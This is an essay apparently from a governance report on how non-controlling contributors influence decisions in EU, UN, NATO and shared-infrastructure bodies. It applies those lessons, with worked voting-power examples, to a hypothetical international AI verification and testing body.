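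Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, had signed the agreement by early December. Two Turkish reports on the signing, Sözcü's *Brexit sonrası dikkat çeken yakınlaşma* and TRT Haber's *AB ile İngiltere arasında güvenlik işbirliğini güçlendirecek anlaşma imzalandı*, describe Britain being allowed to join civilian missions but mention no role in planning them. The agreement does not cover military operations, where the Lords had thought Britain would most need political control.

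Switzerland took much longer to reach the same stage. Ministers authorised talks with it in October 2004, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/580* (2026), but the two sides signed only in March 2026. In the meantime, Switzerland contributed to several missions case by case, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The new agreement between Switzerland and the European Union (2026) covers the chain of command, the operational budget and common costs, as South Korea's did twelve years earlier. Framework agreements seem to make it easier for countries to join a mission but don't seem to give them more influence over it.

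### Who decides and who serves at the UN

The UN separates decisions from contributions even more clearly. Five of the Security Council's fifteen members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent and have a veto. The Council gives a peacekeeping operation its mandate, the UN Secretariat plans and manages it, and member states volunteer the troops. At the Council's *8570th meeting* (2019), Lieutenant General Dennis Gyllensporre, who commanded the UN force in Mali, described strategy as a mix of ends, ways and means. The Council set the ends, the Secretariat wrote the military concept, and contributors provided the means.

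Article 44 of the UN Charter comes closer to giving contributors a share in decisions. When the Security Council has decided to use force and wants troops from a state that is not a Council member, it must first invite that state, if the state wishes, to participate in decisions on how to use its troops. But the article concerns troops that states owe the Council under special agreements provided for in Article 43. No state has ever concluded such an agreement, and peacekeepers come from states that volunteer them.

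India argued for a broader reading at the UN Security Council's *4257th meeting* (2001). Its representative said that the Council had to apply both Articles 43 and 44 whenever it authorised force, and that contributors must therefore participate in its decisions and not merely give their views. The wording makes this reading difficult to support, because Article 44 refers expressly to the obligation in Article 43. Even under India's reading, the right to participate would cover only the use of a state's own contingent, not the whole mandate.

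At the same meeting, Jordan's representative used the November 2000 figures in the table to show that few of the states that decided on operations also bore the main risk.

| UN members in November 2000 | All states | States on the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Total membership | 189 | 15 |
| Contributed any personnel | 88 | 14 |
| Contributed formed units, from platoons upwards | 27 | 9 |
| Contributed battalions | 22 | 2 |

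Almost every Council member could call itself a contributor, but most sent observers, specialists or small units. Jordan argued that this mattered most in dangerous operations, which need battalions. Its preferred remedy was for Council members to be the first to offer troops when they wrote a risky mandate, so that they would share the danger. It saw better consultation as a stopgap.

These figures are 25 years old, and contributions vary between operations, but the burden could still be very uneven much later. In 2019 Germany's ambassador told the UN Security Council that 60 of the 200 soldiers who had died in the UN operation in Mali came from Chad, which was not on the Council that year.

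The General Assembly charges permanent members a higher rate for peacekeeping than for the UN's regular budget, so they can claim to pay for their privileges, while a country such as Chad contributes mainly soldiers. Alexandra Novosseloff, a researcher at the International Peace Institute, said in the 2019 debate that in the UN "those who mandate, pay and contribute personnel are not the same". She thought dialogue between them should therefore be a basic principle of the organisation.

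### The complaints of 2001

The debate in January 2001 came soon after a crisis in Sierra Leone. Singapore, which held the Council's presidency, let contributors speak before Council members, a break with past practice. It invited 21 states from outside the Council to take part without a vote.

The UN Security Council had already issued guidelines for meetings with contributors in 1994 and 1996, after failures in Somalia and Bosnia. Pakistan told the Council that members had largely ignored the guidelines and that the meetings had become "little more than ritualistic briefings by the Secretariat". Contributors received papers late and had little time to prepare. Jordan said it was willing to serve with others anywhere but "not prepared to be the servants of others".

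India gave the most detailed account. It said that in the spring of 2000 the main contributors to the Sierra Leone operation formally asked to join a Council meeting on it. The Council refused and did not reply in writing. On 7 September, heads of state and government meeting as the Council promised to strengthen consultations. Four days later the Council issued a draft resolution that greatly expanded the operation's tasks, despite serious reservations from two of the largest contributors. The Council held its first private meeting with contributors to the operation in early October, only after India and Jordan had decided to withdraw. In December it called another meeting a day after the Secretary-General had published his latest report, which left contributors little to say.

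This account comes from an aggrieved party and does not give the Council's reasons for expanding the mandate. But Singapore's foreign minister, who was chairing, also said relations with contributors were the weakest part of the system and named Sierra Leone as a recent example. The Council may have had good reasons, but the two states, which had thousands of soldiers at risk, got a private hearing after they had already decided to leave.

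India also argued that consultation would improve the Council's decisions. One plan for Sierra Leone split a battalion between two neighbouring towns without allowing for the large, unbridged river between them. Officers from the contributing army could have found the problem on a visit before deployment. According to India, most Council members knew no more about events in Sierra Leone than any outsider and took faulty decisions on trust.

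Pakistan and India proposed different remedies. Pakistan wanted each operation to have a core group of contributors, which would start work while the operation was still an idea and meet again before any change of mandate. It added that this would not replace the Council's role under the Charter. India went further and wanted collective decisions on changes that affected the use of force or the terms on which states had sent troops, because a government that had agreed to one task might find its soldiers carrying out another.

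### Consultation after 2001

In June 2001 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1353. Novosseloff told the Council in 2019 that the resolution laid the foundation for what diplomats call triangular cooperation, between the Council, the Secretariat and the states that contribute troops or police. It set out principles and several possible forms of meeting, and gave a new Council working group the job of developing them. Its stated purpose was to help the Council make appropriate, effective and timely decisions, but it did not promise contributors any power over those decisions.

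Contributors can now attend formal and informal consultations with the Council on a particular operation and raise wider problems in its working group. They can also speak in the General Assembly's committee on peacekeeping and give military advice through the Council's Military Staff Committee.

In a statement in December 2015, fourteen years after the resolution, the Council acknowledged that consultations "do not meet their expectations" and had not reached their full potential (quoted in UN News, *Improved dialogue needed between UN and troop- and police-contributors, Security Council stresses*). It also noted the Secretary-General's view that poor dialogue had frustrated everyone involved and made mandates harder to carry out. This admission is stronger evidence than contributors' complaints because the Council was criticising a procedure it controlled.

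Council members wanted sustained consultation with potential contributors before a mission began, but they added in the statement that it should not delay the mission. Speed matters because people may die during a delay. However, the condition also lets the Council cut consultation short in the cases where a hasty mandate could do contributors the most harm.

In July 2019, speakers were still asking for much the same improvements. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the UN Security Council that his department was ready to discuss options for a mandate with contributors before the Council authorised or renewed an operation. Three African members asked for regular and more substantial meetings. Novosseloff said that none of the initiatives since 2001 had produced a regular and systematic process, and too much still depended on whether a particular Council member took an interest.

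She proposed that about ten main contributors to an operation meet the Council and the Secretariat in private, with no published summary, so that people could speak frankly. They would meet before each mandate renewal, before and after a major review, and during a crisis. For a renewal, the discussion would begin when the "penholder", the Council member responsible for drafting, started work on the text. Contributors could then influence the wording before it was settled, and the Council would keep its power to decide.

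Novosseloff argued that this would also benefit the Council, because contributors who dislike a mandate may carry it out reluctantly or restrict what their troops can do, which harms the operation. Germany agreed that more meetings were needed but preferred to hold them informally, when an operation or subject required it. That would save time on routine meetings with little to discuss, but contributors would still depend on someone else to decide when their views were needed, which is the problem Novosseloff wanted to solve.

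### Why contributors speak too late

Although EU and UN rules differ, contributors to both tend to give their views after the controlling parties have made the main choices. In the EU, a non-member receives its invitation once member states have planned and staffed the mission. At the UN, contributors have often met the Council when a draft was nearly ready or a report was a day old. Contributors can still correct mistakes in carrying out the task, but they have much less chance of changing the task itself, because each change would reopen a compromise among the states that wrote it.

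Some of the delay has practical causes. The UN may not know who will supply troops until it has a mandate to show them, and states are reluctant to commit themselves to an undefined task. The EU has less excuse, since it knows which states have framework agreements. A standing AI oversight arrangement would usually be in the EU's position, because it would know its host, its data suppliers and the states that lent it evaluators before making its next strategic decision.

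An early hearing gives contributors a chance to persuade, but the controlling parties must still have some reason to listen. In the early 1960s, contributors to the UN operation in the Congo could speak at open Council meetings far more often than their successors could in 2001. India supplied 6,000 of the 16,000 troops at one stage, and its defence minister addressed the Council more than once. By India's account, the Council ignored the contributors' advice, and more than half a dozen contributors withdrew.

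A government might lend an evaluator to an AI verification body after the controlling states have agreed to block any model that completes a simulated cyberattack, with a limit of 10 million tokens for each attempt. She knows from AISI's trial that this limit is probably too low for any model to succeed. If the body followed the EU's rules, she could raise the problem as a matter of day-to-day management. But a higher limit would probably cause more models to be blocked, so a state that was home to one of their developers could reply that the limit was part of the agreed threshold and no longer open to discussion. The states could have changed the number more easily if she had raised the problem while they were still drafting, because changing it now would mean renegotiating an agreement between rivals.

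The body could borrow Novosseloff's timetable and consult its evaluators before it sets or renews a threshold, before and after it reviews its tests, and whenever a result is seriously in doubt. The evaluators' governments would have less leverage than India and Jordan had, because they would have no troops to withdraw. But an evaluator can show that a threshold is too low by rerunning the test, whereas a general who warns that a mandate is unworkable may have to wait for events to confirm it.

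## NATO's three-step procedure for associating partners with decisions

NATO asks outside contributors to join a decision before its members give final approval, whereas the EU decides first and then invites others to associate themselves with the result. The *Political Military Framework for Partner Involvement in NATO-Led Operations* (2011) sets out NATO's procedure and replaced rules from 1999. NATO consulted the states then contributing to its operations while writing it. NATO's members, known as allies, are the controlling parties. They decide through the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat and must agree. There were 28 allies in 2011, and there are 32 now.

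### How a state becomes an operational partner

An operational partner is a non-NATO state that contributes forces to a particular operation, or supports it in another way that the North Atlantic Council formally accepts. The state first declares that it is prepared to contribute. The Council can then provisionally recognise it as a potential operational partner.

A state may have to meet several conditions before full recognition. It agrees with NATO on how to protect classified information, on the terms of its participation and on funding, though each country normally pays its own costs. It may also sign a technical memorandum. Finally, NATO's strategic military headquarters, SHAPE, certifies that the forces the state is offering are good enough.

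A potential partner can join the process before military planning starts. While the allies are still assessing a crisis and comparing possible responses, they may invite a state to associate itself with NATO's position and confirm that it is willing to contribute. Once recognised, that state can help develop the responses, but the allies choose whom to invite and when.

An AI verification body could adopt most of these conditions with little change. It would certify a cluster or a team of evaluators instead of a battalion. The agreement on secrets would matter most, because draft thresholds may reveal how the tests work. A contributor that could not satisfy the controlling parties on security would not see the drafts, so it would have no say on them.

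### What partners may discuss

Operational partners can discuss the concept of operations, the detailed operation plan and the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force. They can also discuss later revisions and periodic mission reviews. These discussions take place before formal decision-making starts, in joint meetings with the allies up to the level of the North Atlantic Council.

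NATO normally releases operational documents to allies and partners at the same time. This rule directly addresses the complaint of UN contributors who received papers too late to study them. But NATO promises only "adequate time" for comments and sets no minimum number of days.

The allies may also meet alone on any issue, after which NATO briefs the partners as soon as possible "in an appropriate manner". The allies could therefore settle a disputed point in private and bring a finished compromise to the joint meeting, and the partners cannot prevent this. Banning such meetings would probably not help the partners much, since the allies could hold the same conversations informally and would then not have to brief them.

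### The three steps

When the discussion ends, the decision goes through three steps:

1. The allies provisionally approve it.
2. The operational partners formally associate themselves with it.
3. The allies give their final approval.

Under NATO's 1999 framework, the North Atlantic Council opened the matter, partners discussed it and could associate themselves with the decision, and the Council then decided. The provisional approval added in 2011 lets partners see the exact text the allies are ready to adopt before associating themselves with it. But by then, any further change would reopen a bargain among the allies.

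A partner that disagrees with a decision can decline to associate itself with it, and can also cancel or withdraw its contribution if it thinks this necessary. These appear to be separate choices, because the 1999 framework allowed a partner to dissociate itself and then, "ultimately if deemed necessary", to withdraw. On that reading, a partner can dissociate itself from a decision and still leave its troops in place, which the EU's terms do not allow. NATO's *Troop contributions* also describes "caveats" that governments may attach to limit what their forces do. A partner that disliked a new plan might therefore stay but refuse some of the new tasks.

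A partner's refusal does not prevent the third step. The North Atlantic Council keeps final responsibility for the decision, and nothing in the framework requires all or even most partners to join it. The allies lose the partner's endorsement and perhaps its troops. They have some reason to want the endorsement, because the 1999 framework acknowledged that association gives their decisions "added political weight". A single refusal among twenty partners would take away little of that weight.

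NATO also restricts the posts that partners can fill. In principle, their officers serve only in headquarters in the operation's direct chain of command, up to the headquarters that runs it. In higher headquarters, especially at the strategic level, partners normally have liaison officers or military representatives. Liaison officers represent their governments, while staff officers work for the commander and, under the 1999 framework, were mainly responsible for drafting plans. Partners can therefore comment on a strategic plan in committee, but they rarely hold the staff posts that involve writing it.

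### Australia's complaint

Australia had very little to do with NATO until 2006, when it sent a reconstruction force to Oruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. According to Frühling's *Australia and NATO*, the Australians worked alongside Dutch troops in the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Brendan Nelson, then defence minister, visited Brussels that year because NATO was "running the war". Australia became a "contact country", an informal status that suited a government wary of commitments to NATO's bureaucracy.

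After a new Labor government took office in Australia in late 2007, its defence minister, Joel Fitzgibbon, was shocked to find that the country had no access to NATO's planning documents, as he recalled in The Strategist's *Joel Fitzgibbon’s fight with NATO over its Afghanistan strategy*. He thought Australia might have been getting most of the contents indirectly from the United States. The Australian Government's *National Interest Analysis [2008] ATNIA 27* (2008) describes NATO and Australia exchanging "a significant amount of classified information" under letters signed in 2005, but Fitzgibbon's complaint concerned the plans and strategy for the war.

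By February 2008, Australia had just over 1,000 troops in Afghanistan. Fitzgibbon wrote in *Coalition Blues*, an article in The Diplomat, that this was the largest contingent from outside NATO and the tenth largest overall. Australia therefore had more troops there than over half of the allies did, but they were still only a little over 2% of a force of about 43,000. In *Bone to Pick With NATO On Afghan Deployments* (de Tarczynski, 2008), William Maley, an Australian expert on Afghanistan, said the troops were more important than their share of the force because Oruzgan mattered more to the country's stability than some of the northern provinces.

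Fitzgibbon asked for Australia to be an "equal partner", with access to operational information and a say in future strategy. He argued that no government could decide whether to send troops or keep them in a war without information on the plan's merits and risks. This is a strong argument for access but a weaker one for a say in strategy, because a government that has read the plan can already decide whether to stay.

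Access improved within months. At a meeting in Vilnius in February 2008, ministers from non-NATO contributors sat with all the allies' defence ministers, which Fitzgibbon described as a first seat at the "big table". He still complained on his return that Australia could not see the strategy papers. By the end of March, according to de Tarczynski, NATO had given Fitzgibbon draft documents for its Bucharest summit. Australia had not yet brought into force the binding agreement on protecting secrets that it signed with NATO in September 2007, so the lack of one cannot have been an absolute obstacle to access.

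Frühling credits NATO's secretary general with finally resolving the problems of access. Australia also strengthened its own representation at NATO. It appointed Nelson as its first ambassador there in 2009, and a year later it replaced the colonel who represented its armed forces with a two-star officer. Nelson told Morini (2012), in *Will Australia Embrace NATO?*, that Prime Minister Kevin Rudd had asked him to do whatever he could "to open the doors at NATO". From April 2009, Australia's contingent also grew to around 1,550, according to the Nautilus Institute's *ADF in Afghanistan*.

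The written rules followed these changes. As written, the 1999 framework covered members of the Partnership for Peace, a NATO cooperation programme that Australia did not belong to. The North Atlantic Council did not extend it to all non-NATO contributors until February 2010. The three steps of 2011 were based on practice developed in Afghanistan and Kosovo. Political pressure thus seems to have gained Australia access to the meetings, and the framework then made it harder for NATO to exclude Australia again.

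In April 2011, Rudd, by then foreign minister, gave his government's judgement in an article excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Australia Earns Respect in NATO*. He wrote that NATO used to present contributors with "precooked" decisions, usually with too little time to consult their capitals, but that the format of the latest ISAF foreign ministers' meeting had ensured that their voices were heard.

Rudd was assessing his own government's campaign. Frühling notes that criticism of NATO also helped Labor at home, where it had to defend an unpopular war and deflect demands for more troops. Fitzgibbon may therefore have exaggerated the original problem, and Rudd may have exaggerated the campaign's success. But Frühling also found that NATO had excluded non-member contributors from some discussions, so the grievance had some basis.

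### Whether partners changed any decision

The strategy NATO adopted at Bucharest in April 2008 is the most likely case of Australian influence. Fitzgibbon had wanted more troops from the allies and fewer caveats on their use. The allies promised to fill the remaining shortfalls and to give commanders as much flexibility as possible. NATO Monitor's *Australia Satisfied With NATO Summit* (2008), a blog post quoting a newspaper report, describes Rudd leaving with "a share of the credit". But the United States, with some 15,000 troops in ISAF, was demanding much the same, and Canada had agreed to stay until 2011 only if NATO supplied another 1,000 troops. With two allies pressing so hard, NATO might well have adopted the same strategy without Australia.

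Australia may have had more influence in a smaller group. Its defence minister met his counterparts from seven allies with forces in the south, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. In December 2007 they agreed to work on a strategy for the region, intended to contribute to NATO's own. This gave Australia a chance to help write proposals before they reached the full alliance, although Fitzgibbon did not claim any particular passage as Australian.

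Sweden, which was also outside NATO during the war, has examined its record much more thoroughly. More than 9,500 members of the Swedish armed forces served in Afghanistan, and from 2006 to 2012 Sweden led the team responsible for security in four northern provinces. The Swedish Government's *Sweden in Afghanistan 2001–2021* (2024), the report of an all-party committee, found that this service gave Sweden more insight into NATO, a larger place in its discussions and more opportunities for influence. Many people said gaining this position was perhaps the main reason for Sweden's considerable military effort.

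Yet the committee also concluded that Sweden had limited opportunities to influence the overall direction of the international effort, especially on the military side. Sweden had more influence when it pursued one aim consistently with like-minded countries, as it did on the position of women and girls. Similarly, an earlier inquiry found that Sweden had tried to strengthen the roles of the UN and the EU with little practical effect, because the United States and NATO were the key actors (Swedish Government, *Summary of the Report of the Inquiry on Sweden’s Engagement in Afghanistan*, 2017).

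It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Sweden's status as a partner. Sweden had about 570 soldiers in Afghanistan at its peak in 2011, when the whole force numbered roughly 130,000, and an ally with as few troops might have achieved no more. Neither Frühling nor the Swedish inquiries identify a NATO decision that changed because a partner objected. Partners may have influenced decisions in closed meetings without leaving a public record, but the evidence that they gained access is much stronger than the evidence that they used it to change a decision.

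No procedure inside NATO could have given contributors a say in decisions made outside it, as the end of the war showed. In February 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement that set an end date for the international military presence. The United States alone postponed that date in April 2021, and Sweden left in May. Two states that controlled an AI verification body could likewise settle a threshold between themselves and bring it to the body only for approval. The three steps would then let contributors endorse the result or decline, but give them hardly any chance to shape it.

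### A threshold change with two contributors

Suppose two controlling states run an AI verification body under NATO's procedure, with one contributor hosting the computing cluster and another lending evaluators. The body blocks any model that completes a simulated cyberattack at least once in ten attempts. The controlling states think a single success may be luck, so they propose raising the threshold to three successes.

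The evaluators consider a model that succeeds in one attempt in five on average. If the attempts are independent, the model has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is enough for the present rule to stop it. The proposal would stop it only if it succeeded at least three times, which has about a 32% chance, so the proposal would let it through about two times in three.

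| Date in 2027 | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Release of the draft | All four states receive the proposal and the reasons for it |
| 1 March to 2 April | Discussion | The evaluators' government proposes two successes; the controlling states keep three but add a review after six months |
| 5 April | Provisional approval | The controlling states approve the amended text |
| 26 April | Association | The host joins the decision; the evaluators' government declines |
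| 3 May | Final approval | The controlling states adopt the new threshold |
| 1 June | Entry into force | The body applies the new threshold |

The evaluators' government won the six-month review during the discussion, but its refusal on 26 April did not change the text. The controlling states could have reopened the draft that day, but only if they thought losing the endorsement, and perhaps the evaluators, was worse than negotiating with each other again.

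The government now has until 1 June to choose. If it leaves its evaluators in place, they will apply a threshold it has refused to endorse, and it can state its refusal publicly if its terms allow. If it recalls them, testing will slow until the body finds replacements, but a model with only two successes will still pass. The body should also decide beforehand whether a state that declines keeps its place in later discussions. NATO bases a partner's status on its contribution, which suggests that the state should keep its place as long as its evaluators stay.

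### A fast track for incidents

Nine weeks from draft to adoption is reasonable for a planned change but far too long for an incident. On 10 March, the evaluators might discover that a model already in public use can break into hospital systems in a way no existing threshold covers. The body would then have a day or two to set a new threshold and decide whether to suspend the model.

To save time, the allies may combine the last two steps, so that at a summit the partners associate themselves with a decision as the allies give it final approval. In the example, this could save up to four weeks between provisional and final approval. It would not shorten the five weeks before that, because NATO permits the shortcut only when partners have been fully involved in drafting.

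A fast track for AI incidents would have to postpone most of the discussion until after the decision. The four states could agree on the fast track's limits in advance, through the ordinary three steps. The controlling states might then jointly adopt an emergency threshold on 10 March and suspend the model, telling the contributors and the developer at the same time. The contributors would receive the evidence by 12 March and have two weeks to discuss it. The emergency threshold would expire on 31 March unless the controlling states had taken a replacement through all three steps.

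The expiry date is the most important part because it makes the controlling states return to the contributors if they want to keep the measure. A review without an expiry date would leave contributors commenting on a decision that stood whatever they said, much as UN contributors have done. The controlling states could still avoid this by declaring one emergency after another, so the rules should forbid a second emergency threshold based on the same evidence.

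The fast track should also apply only to stricter thresholds. If a suspension is mistaken, the developer loses several weeks of business, but the body can lift it. If the controlling states loosened a threshold in a hurry and a dangerous model passed, a review might come too late to undo the damage.

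## Votes in proportion to contribution

If votes are proportional to contributions, a state that lends a computing cluster has a measurable say in each decision and, with enough allies, can block it. A NATO partner, by contrast, can decline to join a decision, but its refusal does not count towards the result.

Members turn contributions into votes in four steps. They value what each member supplies, divide each value by the total to get that member's share of the votes, and set a quota, which is the share of votes needed to pass a decision. They also choose which questions to settle this way and which to leave to consensus, equal votes or staff.

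### What compute, evaluators and data are worth

Suppose four states set up an AI verification body and agree to divide votes in proportion to contributions. State A pays $52 million a year. State B lends a cluster for 12 million chip-hours, or about 1,370 chips running all year. State C lends 70 evaluators, and State D supplies hospital records. If the members price a chip-hour at $2, an evaluator at $200,000 a year and the records at $10 million, the contributions total $100 million, and States A, B, C and D hold 52, 24, 14 and 10% of the votes, respectively. These prices are invented, and real members would have reason to dispute each one.

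B could value its compute at what it paid for the chips, at the rent it could have charged, or at what the body would have to pay elsewhere. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, lending them costs B little more than the electricity, but renting the same capacity elsewhere might cost the body a great deal. At $1 a chip-hour, B's share falls to about 14%. At $3 it rises to 32%, and A's share drops to 46%, so A loses its majority even though it pays as much as before. A market rent also leaves out the value of a site that rival states have inspected and trust.

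The members must then decide how often to recalculate. Negotiators for Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, faced this problem when planning to base members' shares on their use of the satellites. INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) treat the period over which to measure use and the interval between adjustments as separate choices. Measuring over a long period reduces the effect of an unusual year, while a long interval between adjustments keeps votes stable but lets them diverge from members' current contributions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, quotes the view that this has happened at the World Bank, where votes once closely matched financial contributions but some large shareholders, especially the United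 States, now have influence out of proportion to their costs.

Evaluators' work is harder to value than chips. If the body values it by salary, a state with low wages gets fewer votes for the same work. Counting every evaluator equally would fix that but would reward states for sending many junior staff. Basing votes on what evaluators find would be worse, because an evaluator who correctly finds nothing dangerous has done the job as well as one who finds a danger.

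The value of data depends on what the body already has. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a loose parallel. It reports on combining up to 32 language models from academic labs. Performance generally rose as the pool grew, but methods that picked one model to answer each question sometimes did worse with more models to choose from. Those methods benefited most when the pool included a specialist in the subject. The body could similarly run its medical tests with and without D's records and count the faults it would have missed without them. But if two hospitals supplied nearly identical records, each set would appear worthless as long as the body had the other. The body also can't make this comparison until D has handed over its records, and by then D has given up most of its bargaining power.

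None of these prices covers access to the models. The developers' home states could claim that this access is worth more than all other contributions combined, and there is no market price to check that claim against.

### How the quota changes the power of a vote

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power, because a vote matters only when it changes the result. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often that happens. A coalition is any combination of members that could vote in favour, and a member is decisive if the coalition wins with that member's vote but loses without it. If member *i* is decisive in *d*ᵢ of all possible coalitions, its index is *d*ᵢ divided by the sum of the *d* values for all members.

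With a quota of just over 50%, A can pass any decision alone. All eight winning coalitions include A, and A is the only decisive member in each. Its index is 100%, and the other three states have no voting power despite supplying almost half the resources.

The table lists every coalition that wins at a quota of 67%, and shows which of them still win at 80%.

| Coalition | Votes | Decisive members at 67% | Decisive members at 80% |
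|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 76 | A, B | Loses |
| A, C, D | 76 | A, C, D | Loses |
| A, B, D | 86 | A, B | A, B, D |
| A, B, C | 90 | A, B | A, B, C |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A | A, B |

At a 67% quota, the members are decisive ten times: A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. Their indices are therefore 50, 30, 10 and 10%. At 80% there are eight decisive votes, and the indices are 37.5, 37.5, 12.5 and 12.5%. B's power rises from zero to 30% and then equals A's, although its contribution and its 24 votes have not changed. C supplies 40% more than D but has the same power as D at each of these quotas. A state negotiating its place in such a body should care about the quota at least as much as about its share.

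Prices affect power less predictably than they affect shares. The next table changes only the price of B's compute.

| Price of a chip-hour | Votes of A, B, C, D (%) | Power at just over 50% | Power at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 59, 14, 16, 11 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 70, 10, 10, 10 |
| $2 | 52, 24, 14, 10 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 30, 10, 10 |
| $3 | 46, 32, 13, 9 | 50, 17, 17, 17 | 50, 30, 10, 10 |

Raising the price from $2 to $3 ends A's sole control of ordinary decisions but changes nothing at 67%. Cutting it to $1 preserves that control but changes the indices at 67%. Small corrections to contributions can matter too. At the original prices, A and C together hold 66 votes, one short of 67. If an auditor moved one point from B to C, A and C could win without D. The indices at 67% would then be 60, 20, 20 and 0, so D would lose all its power even though its own contribution hadn't changed.

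The index treats every coalition as equally likely, a serious weakness when members are rivals. If A and B always opposed each other, only A, C and D together could win at 67%, and D would be far more important than its 10% suggests. At 80%, nothing could pass. Formal votes may also be rare. Forethought notes that the International Monetary Fund's executive board usually seeks consensus, even though amending the fund's rules takes 85% of votes and the United States alone can block that. The weights may still influence the result, because members who know how a vote would end can settle the matter without holding one.

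### Intelsat's votes from use

Intelsat ran a shared system of communications satellites. Its lasting rules came from the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. Members invested money broadly in line with how much they used the satellites, so Intelsat did not have to put a price on contributions such as evaluators or data. *Article IX*, as reproduced by the Japanese space agency JAXA, bases each governor's votes on the investment that came from certain kinds of use, mainly international public telecommunications. Other use could add to a member's investment without adding to its votes.

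No governor could cast more than 40% of the total vote, and the others shared any excess equally. With 20 governors, one entitled to 52% would have given up 12 percentage points, and each of the other 19 would have gained about 0.6. That gain would have been small for a governor with 10% of the votes but large for one with 1%.

A substantive decision passed if it had the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. On a board of 20, a member with the full 40% could keep the others from reaching two-thirds, but 17 of them could still outvote it. That member needed three allies to block a decision and at least three to pass one. The board also reserved seats for groups of small investors from the same region.

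The United States had more power under Intelsat's interim rules. According to Forethought, an important decision needed American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which meant at least some European support. After 60 days the additional requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe, so the Europeans could only delay a decision. The United States had a veto until the 1971 rules ended it. Forethought says the United States could have built a satellite system alone but shared control because it wanted the public-relations benefits of an international one.

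Intelsat's example is encouraging for smaller contributors because a dominant supplier accepted real limits. But tying votes to use, as Intelsat did, would be dangerous in AI oversight. The heaviest user of a testing body would probably be the state whose developers released the most models, and that state would get the most votes on how to test them.

### EuroHPC's votes on particular machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys and operates supercomputers with money from the EU and participating states. It is a closer parallel to AI oversight than Intelsat is, because its members contribute computing equipment as well as money. The 2021 statutes, as published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, give half of the votes to the EU and half to the states. The split among the states depends on the question being voted on, and the EU added another rule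 in 2026.

| Question | What the states' votes depend on | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, budget and senior staff | Each state has an equal share | The EU and at least half of the states' votes |
| Plans for buying supercomputers, and the choice of hosts | Number and population of EU member states | The EU and 55% of member states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a supercomputer, and its transfer, sale or closure | Contributions to that supercomputer | 75% of all votes |
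| Decisions on the public governance body of an AI gigafactory (2026) | Money committed to that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

Contributing money or equipment therefore earns votes on a particular machine, but not on where to put it or what the whole programme is for. The votes last until EuroHPC transfers, sells or closes the machine. States that helped to pay for machines under an earlier regulation and then left EuroHPC kept votes only on those machines.

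The EU can block any decision about a machine, because a decision needs 75% of the votes and the states have only 50% between them. A state that supplies more than half of the states' contributions can do the same. Suppose three states supply 60, 24 and 16% of the states' contributions and so hold 30, 12 and 8% of all votes. The EU and the largest state can pass a decision with their combined 80%, but the EU and the two smaller states have only 70%. The EU and the largest state therefore each have a Banzhaf index of 50%, and the two smaller states have an index of zero. EuroHPC also counts absent members in the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting against.

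Under the 2021 statutes, a contribution in kind counts only if an independent expert or auditor has certified it in advance. This reduces the risk that a state inflates its contribution once it knows how close the next vote will be. The requirement does not specify whether the auditor should use the purchase price, the rent or the replacement cost.

The newer rules avoid the question by counting only money. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) set the terms for AI gigafactories, very large computing facilities for developing and running advanced AI models. A state may give EuroHPC computing time on the state's own machines, but this does not count as a contribution in kind and so earns no votes. Yet the EU is willing to price compute when it is the buyer, since it can support a gigafactory by agreeing to buy computing time in advance. Funders receive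 computing time in proportion to the money they put in. Under these rules, a state in B's position would do better to sell its compute and contribute the proceeds.

Gigafactories also show that funders can protect a project's purpose without paying for most of it. The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match its payment. If they match it exactly, public funders pay at most 34%, and a consortium that can include private companies pays the rest. The consortium runs the facility, but it needs approval from a body representing the EU and the funding states before it significantly changes the facility's strategic purpose, moves critical assets outside the EU or makes certain agreements with foreign users. A testing body could likewise let its largest funder control operations while smaller funders can block a few strategic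 changes.

### The Space Station's chair

Partners in the International Space Station receive a share of its laboratory space and resources, rather than a share of the votes, in return for the modules and services they supply. NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), an agreement between the American and European space agencies, covers decision-making separately. The American, European, Canadian, Japanese and Russian partners sit on a coordination board, which NASA chairs. They are supposed to decide by consensus, but the chair may decide if they can't agree in the time available.

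NASA's power has limits. The chair cannot settle questions that are mainly political, which go to consultations and the dispute resolution procedure. The board also cannot alter a partner's rights under the memorandum. A partner that disputes a decision may refuse to apply it to its own modules until the consultations end. During the station's design and construction, ESA could also appeal a NASA chair's decision to a committee that the two agencies led jointly, though NASA could go ahead with its own parts during the appeal.

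These rules suit a station made of separate modules, because if NASA and ESA disagree about equipment in the European laboratory, work elsewhere can continue. An AI testing threshold is harder to split among contributors. B could delay a new procedure at its own cluster, but C could not keep the old threshold for its evaluators while everyone else used a new one. Most strategic decisions in AI oversight are also political, so under these rules the chair could rarely settle them. The rules would work better for urgent technical questions, such as which cluster should rerun a failed test.

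### An AGI project with votes by equity

Proposals for weighted voting are more concrete for projects that build AI than for those that oversee it. Forethought drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The draft is unfinished and its author does not plan to pursue it, but its figures are specific enough to test.

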